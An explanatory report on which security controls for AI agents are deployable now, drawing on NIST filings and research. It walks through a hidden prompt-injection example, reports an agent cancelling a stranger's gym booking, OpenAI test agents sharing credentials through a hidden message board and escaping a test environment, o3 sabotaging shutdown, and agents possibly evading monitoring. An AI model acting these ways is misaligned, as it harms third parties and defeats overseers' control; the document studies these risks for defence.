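# Security Controls for AI Agents: What Can Be Deployed Now and What Is Still Early-Stage

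## What AI agents are and how a security control is judged ready

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a file editor, an email account or a payment interface. When an agent goes wrong, it may already have sent an email or spent money, whereas a chatbot would only have given its user a bad answer.

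Organisations that use agents have to decide which security controls they can rely on. Some specialists would extend the controls that already protect ordinary software. Others object that those controls don't address the damage an agent can do with access its owner intentionally gave it. Several governments' cyber agencies have written that agents should be used only for low-risk tasks for now. Much of the disagreement is about what particular controls do and how good the evidence for that is.

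Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the term "agent" has no settled definition, which it considered partly a healthy sign. Official wording has nevertheless been fairly stable. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", which equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, keeps nearly the same description but calls the systems "SI agents", for "super intelligence". The important word for security is "discretionary", which means that no programmer fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

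### One request, step by step

An AI office assistant might read its user's email, edit files on a shared drive and buy supplies from an online shop. The user might ask it to order the desk lamp Priya asked for last week and add it to the budget sheet.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment it all runs in. "Harness" and "scaffolding" mean roughly the same thing. In the lamp example, the harness first combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into one long text, then sends it to the model.

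The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool (search mail) and its inputs (Priya, lamp). The harness recognises the format and runs the search using a credential, which is a key or token that lets its holder use a system. The mail server checks only the token, so it would return the same messages to anyone who held it, for any reason.

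The harness then appends Priya's email to the running text and calls the model again. The model writes an order for the shop with an item, a quantity and an address. The harness submits the order with a second credential, tied to the company's account. The shop charges the account and ships a lamp. One more call adds a row to the budget sheet, and the model ends with a message to the user. Anthropic describes the general pattern as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person's input.

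The user has in effect passed some authority to the assistant, which security people call delegation. The assistant exercises that authority only through the harness and its credentials, so that is a natural place to put a limit. Suppose the company wants no purchase above $100 without the user's approval. It can write that rule into the model's instructions, which the model will probably follow, or it can program the harness to reject any such order that lacks an approval. The second option is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software outside the model enforces the rule regardless of what the model outputs.

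### How prompt injection works

Now suppose the search for "lamp" also turns up a message from a stranger. The message has a paragraph about lighting, followed by an instruction for the assistant, in white type on a white background, to forward this month's invoices to an outside address. The user never sees the instruction, but the harness copies it into the running text with everything else. If the model's next output is a call to the mail-forwarding tool, the harness runs it with a valid token and the invoices leave the company.

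This is called prompt injection. The agent reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The stranger did this without stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail server.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes the input. This works because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model predicts the next token (a word or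 piece of a word) from all the text so far, and both the company's instructions and the stranger's email are part of that text.

Developers have tried to supply the missing boundary by labelling each stretch of text with its source (system, user, tool output) and training models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models represent text internally according to those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, a "probe", to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied the probe to text whose style and label did not match. In one model, text that read like a user's message but carried the tool label registered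 as user text at 87.6 per cent and as tool output at 9.3 per cent. If the label had determined the result, the figures would have been close to zero and 100.

So the model's internal representation of who is speaking seems to depend more on how a passage sounds, which the stranger controls, than on the label, which the developer controls. The probes need access to a model's internals, so the direct evidence presumably covers only models with downloadable weights. Models ignore many crude injections. Ye and colleagues think this is mostly because the models have learned to recognise familiar attacks, and this defence weakens when the attack is new.

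David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In this case, the assistant has a right to the invoices that the stranger lacks. On this view, the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and ask what the attacker could then do, which is at worst everything the assistant's tools can do. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response to NIST from the AI search company Perplexity, takes a compatible view based on the history of computing. Each new platform has had trouble keeping code and data apart, and agents may be the worst case yet because plain text now functions as code.

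### Four controls

Least privilege means giving each program or person only the access its work requires. The office assistant might have a scoped credential, which permits only named actions, such as reading its own user's mailbox. A task-scoped permission also expires when the task is done, in this case once the lamp is ordered. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), written with agencies from four other countries, gives an example of excessive access, an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

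A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. Phones run apps this way. For agents, Anthropic lists process sandboxes, virtual machines, filesystem boundaries and controls on outbound traffic. If the office assistant writes a script to tidy the budget sheet, a sandbox can keep that script out of the payroll folder. However, the sandbox doesn't limit what the assistant sends through a mail tool it is allowed to use.

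An audit trail is a record of an agent's actions that lets a third party reconstruct what happened. It is tamper-evident if altering it leaves a detectable trace. Even an intact record can be misleading. ASD's ACSC describes a hijacked procurement agent whose logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

Attestation is signed evidence, which another party can check, of what software is running and where. The evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates code and can sign a measurement of it. The online shop could in principle ask for proof that an order came from the approved version of the assistant, but that version might still have placed the order because of a stranger's email.

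### Asking how mature a control is

NIST formally asked about readiness in its January 2026 request, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran until 9 March. The request covered agents whose actions make persistent changes outside the agent system, and excluded ordinary chatbots. It listed three sources of risk specific to systems that contain a model: hostile data (prompt injection or poisoned training data), models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security.

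NIST then asked which controls could improve agent security and how mature they were "in research and in practice". It suggested three groups of controls. Some change the model, for example by making it more robust to injection. Others restrict or monitor the system around it, and others require human involvement, such as approval of consequential actions. NIST also asked how mature the methods were for assessing agents and for monitoring the environments where they run. It asked how far developers and deployers had adopted existing cybersecurity guidelines, what hindered adoption, and whether existing best practices "may not be appropriate" for agents in some respects. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that the established principles still matter but need adapting.

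The terms for describing attacks on AI agents and the defences against them are still changing. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations with a new focus on agents, came out as a draft on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. The centre that issued the January request has also changed its name, which now includes "Super Intelligence".

Dividing controls into those "in research" and those "in practice" is useful but rough, because a control can be widely used without anyone knowing whether it works. Four narrower tests are easier to apply.

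1. Working implementations exist. An organisation can buy the control, or install it from published code, without having to invent it first.
2. A standard or shared format exists. One company's product can read what another's produces, and an outside auditor knows what to look for. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, is an example of a shared format, though for connections in general and not for any one control.
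3. The control is in use in live systems, with real users and real credentials, and not only in a demonstration.
4. Someone has measured its effect against attackers who adapt, meaning attackers who study the defence and change their approach until something gets through.

The last test is the hardest to pass and the one a control can most easily seem to pass when it hasn't. Testing against a fixed set of known attacks shows only how a defence handles those attacks. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks failed almost every time against people or programs that kept adjusting their attacks. There are also few shared tools for better testing. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to injection, and that companies' own tests used different methods and were not independently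 verified. Li and colleagues list adaptive benchmarks among the gaps in research and standards.

A control can do well on one test and poorly on another because the tests measure different things. Source labels are an extreme case. They easily pass the first and third tests because developers have built them into the models that people use every day, but evidence from the probes suggests that the boundary they are supposed to draw is weak. Conversely, a research group can measure a careful design against determined attackers while no product offers it. A standards body can also publish a log format before anybody writes logs in it.

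The fourth test applies differently to deterministic controls. The stranger cannot add a permission to a token by rewording the email. But an adaptive attacker can look for a mistake in the set-up, such as a second, broader token in a shared folder, and the agent may find it too. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Testing these controls therefore has to cover the whole installation and treat the agent itself as a possible attacker.

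A control counts as deployable if an organisation can buy or build it today and knows its limits. It must pass the first test, and there must be enough evidence, from measurement or from the way the control works, to establish those limits. A missing standard makes a deployable control more expensive and harder to audit, and limited use in live systems is a reason for caution, but neither disqualifies it. A control is early-stage if it works only in research settings or if nobody has validated its effect, which can be true even of a product with thousands of customers. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, makes a similar distinction. It includes sandboxing, least privilege and audit logs among the established practices and describes defence against prompt injection as ongoing work.

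Either label applies to a control only with respect to a specific claim about what it does. For example, a sandbox may be deployable for keeping the office assistant's scripts out of the payroll folder. If a vendor sells the same sandbox as protection against prompt injection, that claim needs its own evidence.

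## The case for extending established security controls to agents now

NIST's January request drew more than 930 comments, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and found more than 80 of them substantive. The most common recommendation was for NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new regime for agents.

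On this view, an agent is software with an unusual component in the middle. It runs on servers, holds credentials and calls other programs, and security teams have decades of practice at limiting software that does those things. At its strongest, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A deterministic control outside the model holds whatever an attacker persuades the model to do.
2. Organisations already have many such controls, and employ people who know how to run them.
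3. Waiting for a separate regime would leave today's agents with less protection than they could have.
4. **So** organisations should apply the established controls now, and add to them where agents need something new.

### Who holds this view

Wallsten and Oh Lam write that "almost everyone" wants NIST to add agent-specific supplements to its existing documents, including SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Among the supporters, they name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, two trade associations (ITI and USTelecom) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. "Almost everyone" is their impression rather than a count, but in NIST's own summary of the responses, AI 800-5 (May 2026), Riggs and colleagues also report agreement on adapting established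 principles. They add that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are a barrier to adoption.

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a blog post summarising the response from Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues that existing frameworks "should be extended for agent-specific considerations rather than replaced". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) similarly accepts that agents introduce some novel risks but thinks existing practices can address many of the security concerns. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, also wants to modernise traditional defences without replacing them.

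These filers have their own interests. AWS sells the controls it recommends, and the trade associations want to avoid binding rules. TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, warned NIST against "premature, overly prescriptive" requirements. The associations' filings combine a technical claim, that existing controls work on agents, with a preference for voluntary guidance. A reader could accept either without the other. CSET does not sell these controls, so its support probably deserves slightly more weight.

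Some filers put more weight on what existing controls lack. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told NIST that existing frameworks do not fully address the national security vulnerabilities that agents introduce. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) called traditional approaches "insufficient" for the full range of problems. It argued that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools, but that the model and the harness carry risks the designers of those controls did not anticipate. This argument is compatible with extending the old controls, though it suggests that the additions will be substantial.

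### Why a control outside the model holds

AWS describes language models as "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms". Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two think tanks, CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, cited adaptive attacks that got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90 per cent of the time.

AWS therefore wants a "security box", a set of deterministic controls that fix which tools the agent can use, what it can do with them and which data it can reach. All the agent's interactions with the outside world have to pass through it. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and two security vendors, Elastic and CrowdStrike, also argue for at least one deterministic layer outside the model.

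Suppose the stranger's hidden instruction to the office assistant in the previous section succeeds, and the model writes a call to the mail tool that would send the month's invoices to an outside address. In a security box, the call first reaches a gateway that allows attachments to go only to company addresses. The recipient isn't on the gateway's list, so the gateway rejects the call. It never interprets the stranger's paragraph, so rewording that paragraph can't change the result. AWS offers a gateway that can check individual parameters of a call, such as the recipient, as well as whether the agent may use the tool.

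This property is strong and doesn't depend on predicting how the model will behave. AWS adds that "Model manipulation cannot bypass these controls", which is true only if the controls leave no gaps. If the assistant can also run scripts with an open network connection, a script could send the invoices without using the mail tool.

Someone also has to write the right rule. The $100 purchase limit from the earlier example would stop a single $120 order but allow two $60 orders. More generally, incidents might come "from the specific order and combination of tool calls", as OpenAI told NIST in a passage quoted in the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A weekly spending cap would catch the split order, but only if someone had thought to set one beforehand.

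Strict rules can also block legitimate work. The rule on attachments would stop the user from sending an invoice to a supplier. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA told NIST that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, and that their unpredictable behaviour is hard to manage with "rule-based security controls". BSA and AWS can both be right, because a fixed rule is good at blocking an action altogether but much worse at telling proper from improper uses of a permitted action. TechNet acknowledges that agents can do harm while staying within their granted permissions.

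For that reason, most of the filers quoted here want a second kind of defence. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, compares deterministic measures to a car's seatbelts and brakes, and "reasoning-based" defences to a driver who can sense a hazard and react. TechNet's examples of adaptive defences include continuous monitoring and anomaly detection. These defences are less settled, and Wallsten and Oh Lam report that filers consider monitoring essential but immature. AWS expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some of the fixed constraints in its box. Those parts of the box would then depend on a model's judgement again, and the simple argument for trusting the box would no longer apply to them.

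### What organisations already have

Working implementations exist. AWS runs agents inside small virtual machines using Firecracker, an open-source program, and its teams have formally verified some of the security-critical parts, which means they proved mathematically that those parts have specified properties. Researchers have proposed extensions to OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, that would let an agent act for a user under its own credentials. Bengio and colleagues take this work to show that delegation to agents is feasible within the web's existing architecture. Some of the adaptation is also under way. A recent CTA standard for machine-learning systems includes prompt injection through retrieved content among its threats, and access controls and data segregation among its remedies.

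A team that already decides which employees can read the payroll folder can make the same decision about an agent, although it may need help working out what the agent's tools can do.

A better reason to start with familiar controls is that agents seem to fail where those controls apply. According to TechNet, practitioners consistently find that many of the most consequential vulnerabilities lie in the surrounding system and its connections, not in the model alone. Its examples include credentials exposed to agent workflows, weak authentication for agents' actions and failure to enforce least privilege across tools. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a bad configuration can turn a localised prompt manipulation into a broader breach. AWS adds that old problems such as session hijacking and code injection also affect agents, and that excessive privileges matter more because agents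 act faster and at greater scale than people.

If this is accurate, established controls could prevent a lot of damage even while prompt injection remains unsolved. However, TechNet does not quantify "many", and some of its members sell cybersecurity services. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but they mean AI incidents in general, not just those involving agents.

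### Would a separate regime delay protection?

A new regime would need its own definitions, standards, products and auditors, while SP 800-53 is available today. An organisation that waited for the new regime would have to run agents without it in the meantime, or not use them.

The trade associations mostly base this case on harm to business. CCIA wants new laws only where there is a demonstrable gap, because overlapping ones could stifle innovation. TechNet says that uncertainty about compliance already hinders adoption in regulated sectors. The claim about lost protection is more of an inference. It is a good reason to apply established controls now, but not to hold off on developing a new framework, because those controls can stay in place while a new standard is written.

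Extending the old frameworks also takes time. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues described NIST's reports adapting its controls to multi-agent threats as still planned. Some of the existing guidance doesn't fit agents. Microsoft supports extending the frameworks, but according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it told NIST that the federal guidance on incidents does not suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

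Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST picks could be hard to replace, a concern the filings largely leave out. Even a voluntary NIST standard is likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to enter government purchasing rules and insurance criteria. Wallsten and Oh Lam see agent identity as the clearest example, because several companies are promoting their own approaches as the foundation. They don't think any one firm could currently dictate the framework, since the filers work at many layers of the agent business. Still, building on what exists would favour companies whose products already match it, which gives those companies a commercial reason to recommend it.

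### Agreement across countries

The Singapore Consensus allows a check on whether the agreement extends beyond Washington. It came out of a conference in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents draws on two bodies of material: research and developers' accounts of their own systems, and standards, laws and official guidance from several jurisdictions. Where several sources have independently adopted or recommended the same practice, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a signal of convergence. They arrive at ten principles:

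| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | The minimum access for the current task, adjusted as the task changes |
| | Traceable identity | A verifiable identifier for each agent, with scoped and time-limited credentials |
| | Auditability | Records that let authorised parties reconstruct and verify the agent's actions |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Release criteria that fit the agent's autonomy and setting |
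| | Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| | Multi-agent stability | Resilience to failures that arise when agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent has not drifted from its validated behaviour |
| | Interruptibility | A way for people to pause, stop or reverse actions, which the agent cannot tamper with |
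| | Legibility | An account of the agent's decisions that people can understand |
| | Human oversight | Human decisions at defined points, in proportion to the risk |

Agreement is strongest at the design stage, on least privilege, identity and logging. Bengio and colleagues call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. Singapore's technology regulator recommends it, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud offer identity services for agents. Regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions.

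The ten principles vary in maturity. Those from established security engineering have more interoperable implementations, while multi-agent security and the agentic supply chain (the outside tools and components an agent depends on) still have many open problems. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say there is less convergence on agents than on older areas of AI risk. They also leave out agents that function exactly as engineered but effectively pursue misaligned goals.

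People can agree on least privilege but mean different things by it. Traditionally, it meant giving a program a small, fixed set of permissions. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google wants an agent's permissions to change with its task and its user's current intent. The traditional version is well understood, but Google's requires some way to work out what the user intends, and if a model does that, decisions about permissions are no longer fully deterministic.

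### How much agreement proves

A count of endorsements shows that people accept a control. It can also show that products exist and that companies use them, which are two of the four tests in the previous section, but not that the control works against attackers who adapt, as the wide use of source labels illustrates.

The endorsements are also less independent than they look. Bengio and colleagues use the NIST filings of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as evidence, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sits on their steering committee, so the Singapore report and the NIST docket overlap. Within the docket, TechNet, CCIA and the Frontier Model Forum all recommend combining deterministic controls with "reasoning-based defenses", in nearly the same words, presumably because they drew on a common source. A common source is a less likely explanation for agreement between a Chinese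 ministry and an American cloud company, but least privilege is standard teaching in computer security, so each could have recommended it out of professional habit, without new evidence about agents.

The case for deterministic controls doesn't depend on the endorsements, because an administrator can test these controls directly. They can give the office assistant a read-only token, tell it to delete a message and check that the mail server refuses. That test shows what the token does in that installation. Anomaly detection has no equivalent test, because whether it catches an attack depends on how closely the attack resembles normal work. Someone has to measure how well it detects attackers who are trying to blend in, and agreement among filers is a poor substitute for that measurement.

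## The case that established controls miss harm done within an agent's permissions

Most established controls stop people and programs from doing things they have no right to do. Microsoft described a different kind of failure when it complained to NIST that federal incident guidance does not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. Anthropic made a detailed version of this argument in its March 2026 filing. It wrote that NIST's frameworks for securing AI cover attacks by outsiders and deliberate misuse, but have no category for harm within permissions. This is damage an agent does using only access it was properly granted, when nobody has hijacked it and nothing has broken.

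Anthropic recommends established controls such as least privilege and sandboxing in the same filing, but it claims that some harm would remain even if an organisation applied them well.

### What counts as an incident

SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from a federal statute. In Anthropic's reading, an event must happen "without lawful authority" and must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. (Roughly, the wrong people can see the data, the data are no longer intact, or the right people can't reach the data.) Anthropic thinks neither condition fits harm that an agent does within its permissions. An agent that uses a calendar its user gave it access to arguably has lawful authority. The harm is also often an action in the world, which a definition about the state of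 data was not designed to capture.

Whether an event is classed as an incident matters because security teams organise containment, notification and recovery around incidents. If an event doesn't qualify, they may have no procedure for it, and it may go uncounted.

However, the definition has a second half, which Anthropic does not quote. As Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current edition of SP 800-61, give it, an incident is an occurrence that does either of the following:

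1. It jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, without lawful authority.
2. It violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

The statute, in the U.S. Code (2020), joins the two conditions with "or", so an event can meet the second even if the agent was fully authorized to act. NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* collects the agency's variants of the definition, one of which also omits "without lawful authority" from the first condition.

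A company could therefore bring much agent harm under the official definition of an incident by writing a policy. If the policy forbids agents to contact anyone without approval, an unapproved message is an incident, whichever tool the agent used to send it. So Anthropic's claim seems too strong as a reading of the definition. It is more convincing as a description of practice, because a specific policy covers only what its author foresaw, and this harm arises in ways nobody foresaw. A general policy that agents must do what their users intend would cover more, but whether an incident occurred would then depend on what the user meant, which people may disagree about afterwards.

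Anthropic found the same assumption, that harm starts with an attacker or a deliberate misuser, across five NIST documents:

| Document | Subject | What Anthropic found missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 (2025 edition) | Attacks on machine-learning systems | Failures caused by design flaws, with no adversary involved |
| AI 800-1 (2025 draft) | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Accidental harm to public safety, which a footnote excludes |
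| AI 600-1 (2024) | Risks of generative AI | Misaligned or badly specified goals, which were in the first draft but not the final version |
| SP 800-218A (2024) | Secure development of AI models | Deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 (2025) | Incident response | Ways to detect a system that has valid credentials but pursues the wrong goal (all seven sample incidents involve an attacker) |

Anthropic considers each of these boundaries reasonable on its own, but the gaps between them are a problem. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a slide presentation by AI 100-2's first author, separates adversarial risks from "inherent" ones such as errors and hallucinations. It refers the inherent risks to other standards and names SP 800-218A. SP 800-218A excludes operation, so an error that appears only once an agent is running can fall outside both documents.

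Anthropic's review dates from March. In their October incident guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA at least treat the agent as a possible source of trouble, warning operators that agents will exploit misconfigurations.

Anthropic asks NIST for a shared vocabulary for these failures, but concedes that no definition can settle in advance which behaviour counts as one. Its filing calls them "not bugs in the conventional sense", a wording in which Anthropic has a stake because it sells the model. A user who had lost a month of email might well call the misreading a defect.

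### Three examples

Anthropic illustrates the argument with three scenarios, which it does not present as real events. Three remedies are worth trying on each: tighter permissions, information-flow rules that restrict where data can go based on where it came from, and an undo function that can reverse the action afterwards.

In the first scenario, a user tells an agent to delete the last month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The user meant only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes all of the month's emails and everything that person ever sent, which is arguably the more literal reading. Suppose 600 emails arrived last month, the person has sent 200 over the years, and 15 of those 200 arrived last month. The user expected to lose 15 emails but loses 600 + 200 − 15 = 785.

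Taking away the agent's permission to delete would prevent this, but it would also prevent the task. A permission covering only the 15 emails would be ideal, but someone would have to derive it from the user's sentence, and a model could misread the sentence in the same way. A crude cap works better. If the mail server requires approval to delete more than 50 messages, the user sees that the agent is about to delete 785 and can stop it. Information-flow rules don't help, because deleting mail doesn't send data anywhere. An undo function helps a lot. If the server keeps deleted mail for 30 days, a user who notices in time can get everything back. Neither the cap nor the undo function helps with mistakes that are too small to trigger the cap and that nobody notices within the month.

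In the second scenario, an agent without email access sends a colleague a message by writing it into the calendar invitation for a one-on-one meeting. Permission to edit shared events thus also lets the agent send text. Read-only calendar access would prevent this, but the agent could no longer schedule meetings. A finer permission might let it change an event's time but not its description. Anthropic notes that support for such fine-grained limits is uneven in today's protocols.

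An information-flow rule fits this case better. The company could require approval before anything the agent writes reaches another person through any tool. Someone would still have to list the routes a message could take, including comments on shared documents, file names and even the choice of a meeting time. Undoing the agent's action does little once the colleague has read the invitation.

The agent may not have done anything wrong. Editing the calendar was sensible if the user wanted to tell Priya that a meeting would start late, but the same edit could be a serious breach if the company had withheld email to keep client data from leaving. Anthropic itself says that whether an approach is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see.

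In the third scenario, a company bars an agent from the HR system, but the agent deduces salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read. For example, if the budget allots $400,000 to a team of four and three offer letters add up to $290,000, the agent can deduce that the fourth person earns $110,000.

Least privilege deals with part of this, since offer letters shouldn't be in a shared folder, where a curious employee could do the same subtraction. But an agent that prepares the budget has to be able to read it. Ordinary file permissions also apply to one file at a time, so they can't allow access to either of two documents while forbidding access to both. An information-flow system could label both as pay data, apply that label to whatever the agent writes after reading them, and show the result only to people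 cleared to see salaries. The agent could still work out the figure but couldn't pass it to the wrong person, which matters because a disclosure can't be undone once someone has read it. However, the label would also attach to harmless summaries, and public information would carry no label.

In each scenario, ordinary software could have prevented or limited much of the damage if someone had anticipated the path the agent took. This supports the established controls, but relying on them places a heavy burden on whoever writes the rules, who must anticipate every harmful path because an agent can do damage through any that were missed.

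### The gym-booking incident

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case in which an AI agent harmed a stranger. A man named Andrew had asked his agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with a Claude model that Willison (2026) identifies as Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

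Andrew was fourth on a waitlist and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place, as a test, and that he was now third. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The booking software didn't check whether a user was entitled to make a cancellation, but it did check whether a user was entitled to make a reservation or join a waitlist, so it blocked the agent from doing either on the other person's behalf.

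Accounts differ on the order of events, which affects who is to blame. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the cancellation after Andrew's request, while The Next Web, citing the ABC, places it before. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. That explanation works only if the request came first. The details come largely from the agent's messages to Andrew, and the company behind the booking software declined to discuss specific security matters.

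The day after the story appeared, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) connected it to "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. ASD noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the method.

The case is less clear-cut than Anthropic's three scenarios. The agent didn't steal a password, and the server accepted its request. But Andrew had no right to cancel a stranger's place, so he could not give the agent that right. Under the American definition, the cancellation would probably count as an incident, because it altered someone else's record without authority. The missing safeguard was also conventional. People who favour extending established controls would say the server should have checked that the place belonged to the person cancelling it.

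Andrew, however, couldn't fix the gym's software. He could have programmed the harness to cancel only reservations in his own name, but few people would think to do that before booking a gym class. Graham Barlow, a TechRadar writer, now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. These instructions work only if the model follows them.

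Other incident schemes can record such cases based on the harm to people, regardless of whether the agent had authority to act. The OECD's AI incident monitor listed the case as *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) because the agent's conduct could deny other users fair access. The entry includes AI-generated text and does not represent the OECD's official views.

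### Three gaps in the existing frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, takes the argument beyond the definition of an incident. In the institute's filing, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) accepts that NIST's existing frameworks are relevant and that organisations should apply least privilege to agents, but identifies three gaps and asks NIST for extensions to fill them.

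The first gap is that established controls assume a system has a fixed attack surface (the points where something can go wrong or get in) and gives predictable outputs for its inputs. An agent's behaviour can change because of a sentence it reads, with no change to its code. Ordinary software isn't entirely fixed either, since every update can open new holes. Still, an administrator can list the functions of a conventional calendar program, while there is no obvious limit to what an agent might do with a calendar.

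The second gap concerns the chain of authority, which Mallah calls the "principal hierarchy": the user, the developer, the platform, the agent and any subagents. The existing frameworks don't specify whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Anthropic says its customers in regulated industries are already asking a related question: if agent A delegates a task to agent B, which then calls agent C, does C receive A's credentials?

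Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attacker posted a bug report to the project with an instruction hidden in its title, then exploited several more vulnerabilities to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. A blog post that Krebs on Security quotes calls this the supply-chain equivalent of a confused deputy, because developers had authorised Cline to act for them and Cline in effect passed that authority to a separate agent. This isn't a case of harm within permissions, because an attacker was involved, but the same uncertainty about inherited authority would exist without one.

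The third gap is the behaviour of many agents together. Suppose ten office assistants, all running on the same model, see the same notice that printer toner is low, and each orders $90 worth. Each order is under the company's $100 limit, but together they total $900. A shared spending cap would catch that. Behaviour that nobody has imagined is harder to write a rule against. Mallah's example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents produced a new "religion" and new malware that no individual designer had intended. The filing doesn't establish how much of this came from people prompting the agents.

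OpenAI's account of its agents, as Axios reports it, is stronger evidence. During internal testing, the agents found they could leave messages for later agents inside the company's systems, and used these messages to share credentials and ways to exploit software. Researchers dealing with a server outage wiped this message board without knowing it existed. Within two days the agents had built another. The agents were also breaking out of a test environment, so the case goes well beyond permitted access. But it is a real version of the calendar scenario, in which a system built for one purpose became a channel for messages and its operators didn't notice. Mallah says nobody has a validated method for detecting such coordination.

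### How far the comparison with human insiders holds

Mallah also describes agents as a "synthetic insider threat". An agent with legitimate access could pursue the wrong goal from inside an organisation, gathering data and credentials through steps that are each permitted and would not individually set off an alarm. Mallah says an agent able to navigate a complex organisation could also work out how its monitoring operates and stay below the alarm threshold, because "it is the same capability". The Singapore report does not cover agents of this kind.

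Mallah's evidence comes mostly from tests. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 trials by the research group Palisade. Those trials suggest that a model can act against its operators' wishes, but they don't show an agent quietly accumulating access over months in a real company, which Mallah presents as possible in principle.

One reply is that organisations have always had to trust people who might abuse their access. Banks have one employee enter a payment and another approve it. Companies cap what a manager can spend alone, compare orders with deliveries, and review who still needs access to what. The problem also appears in official statistics. Of the nine categories US federal agencies use to report incidents, "Improper Usage" was the largest in fiscal 2020, according to GovWin IQ's *OMB Cybersecurity Metrics Show Agencies Struggle to Report Effectively*.

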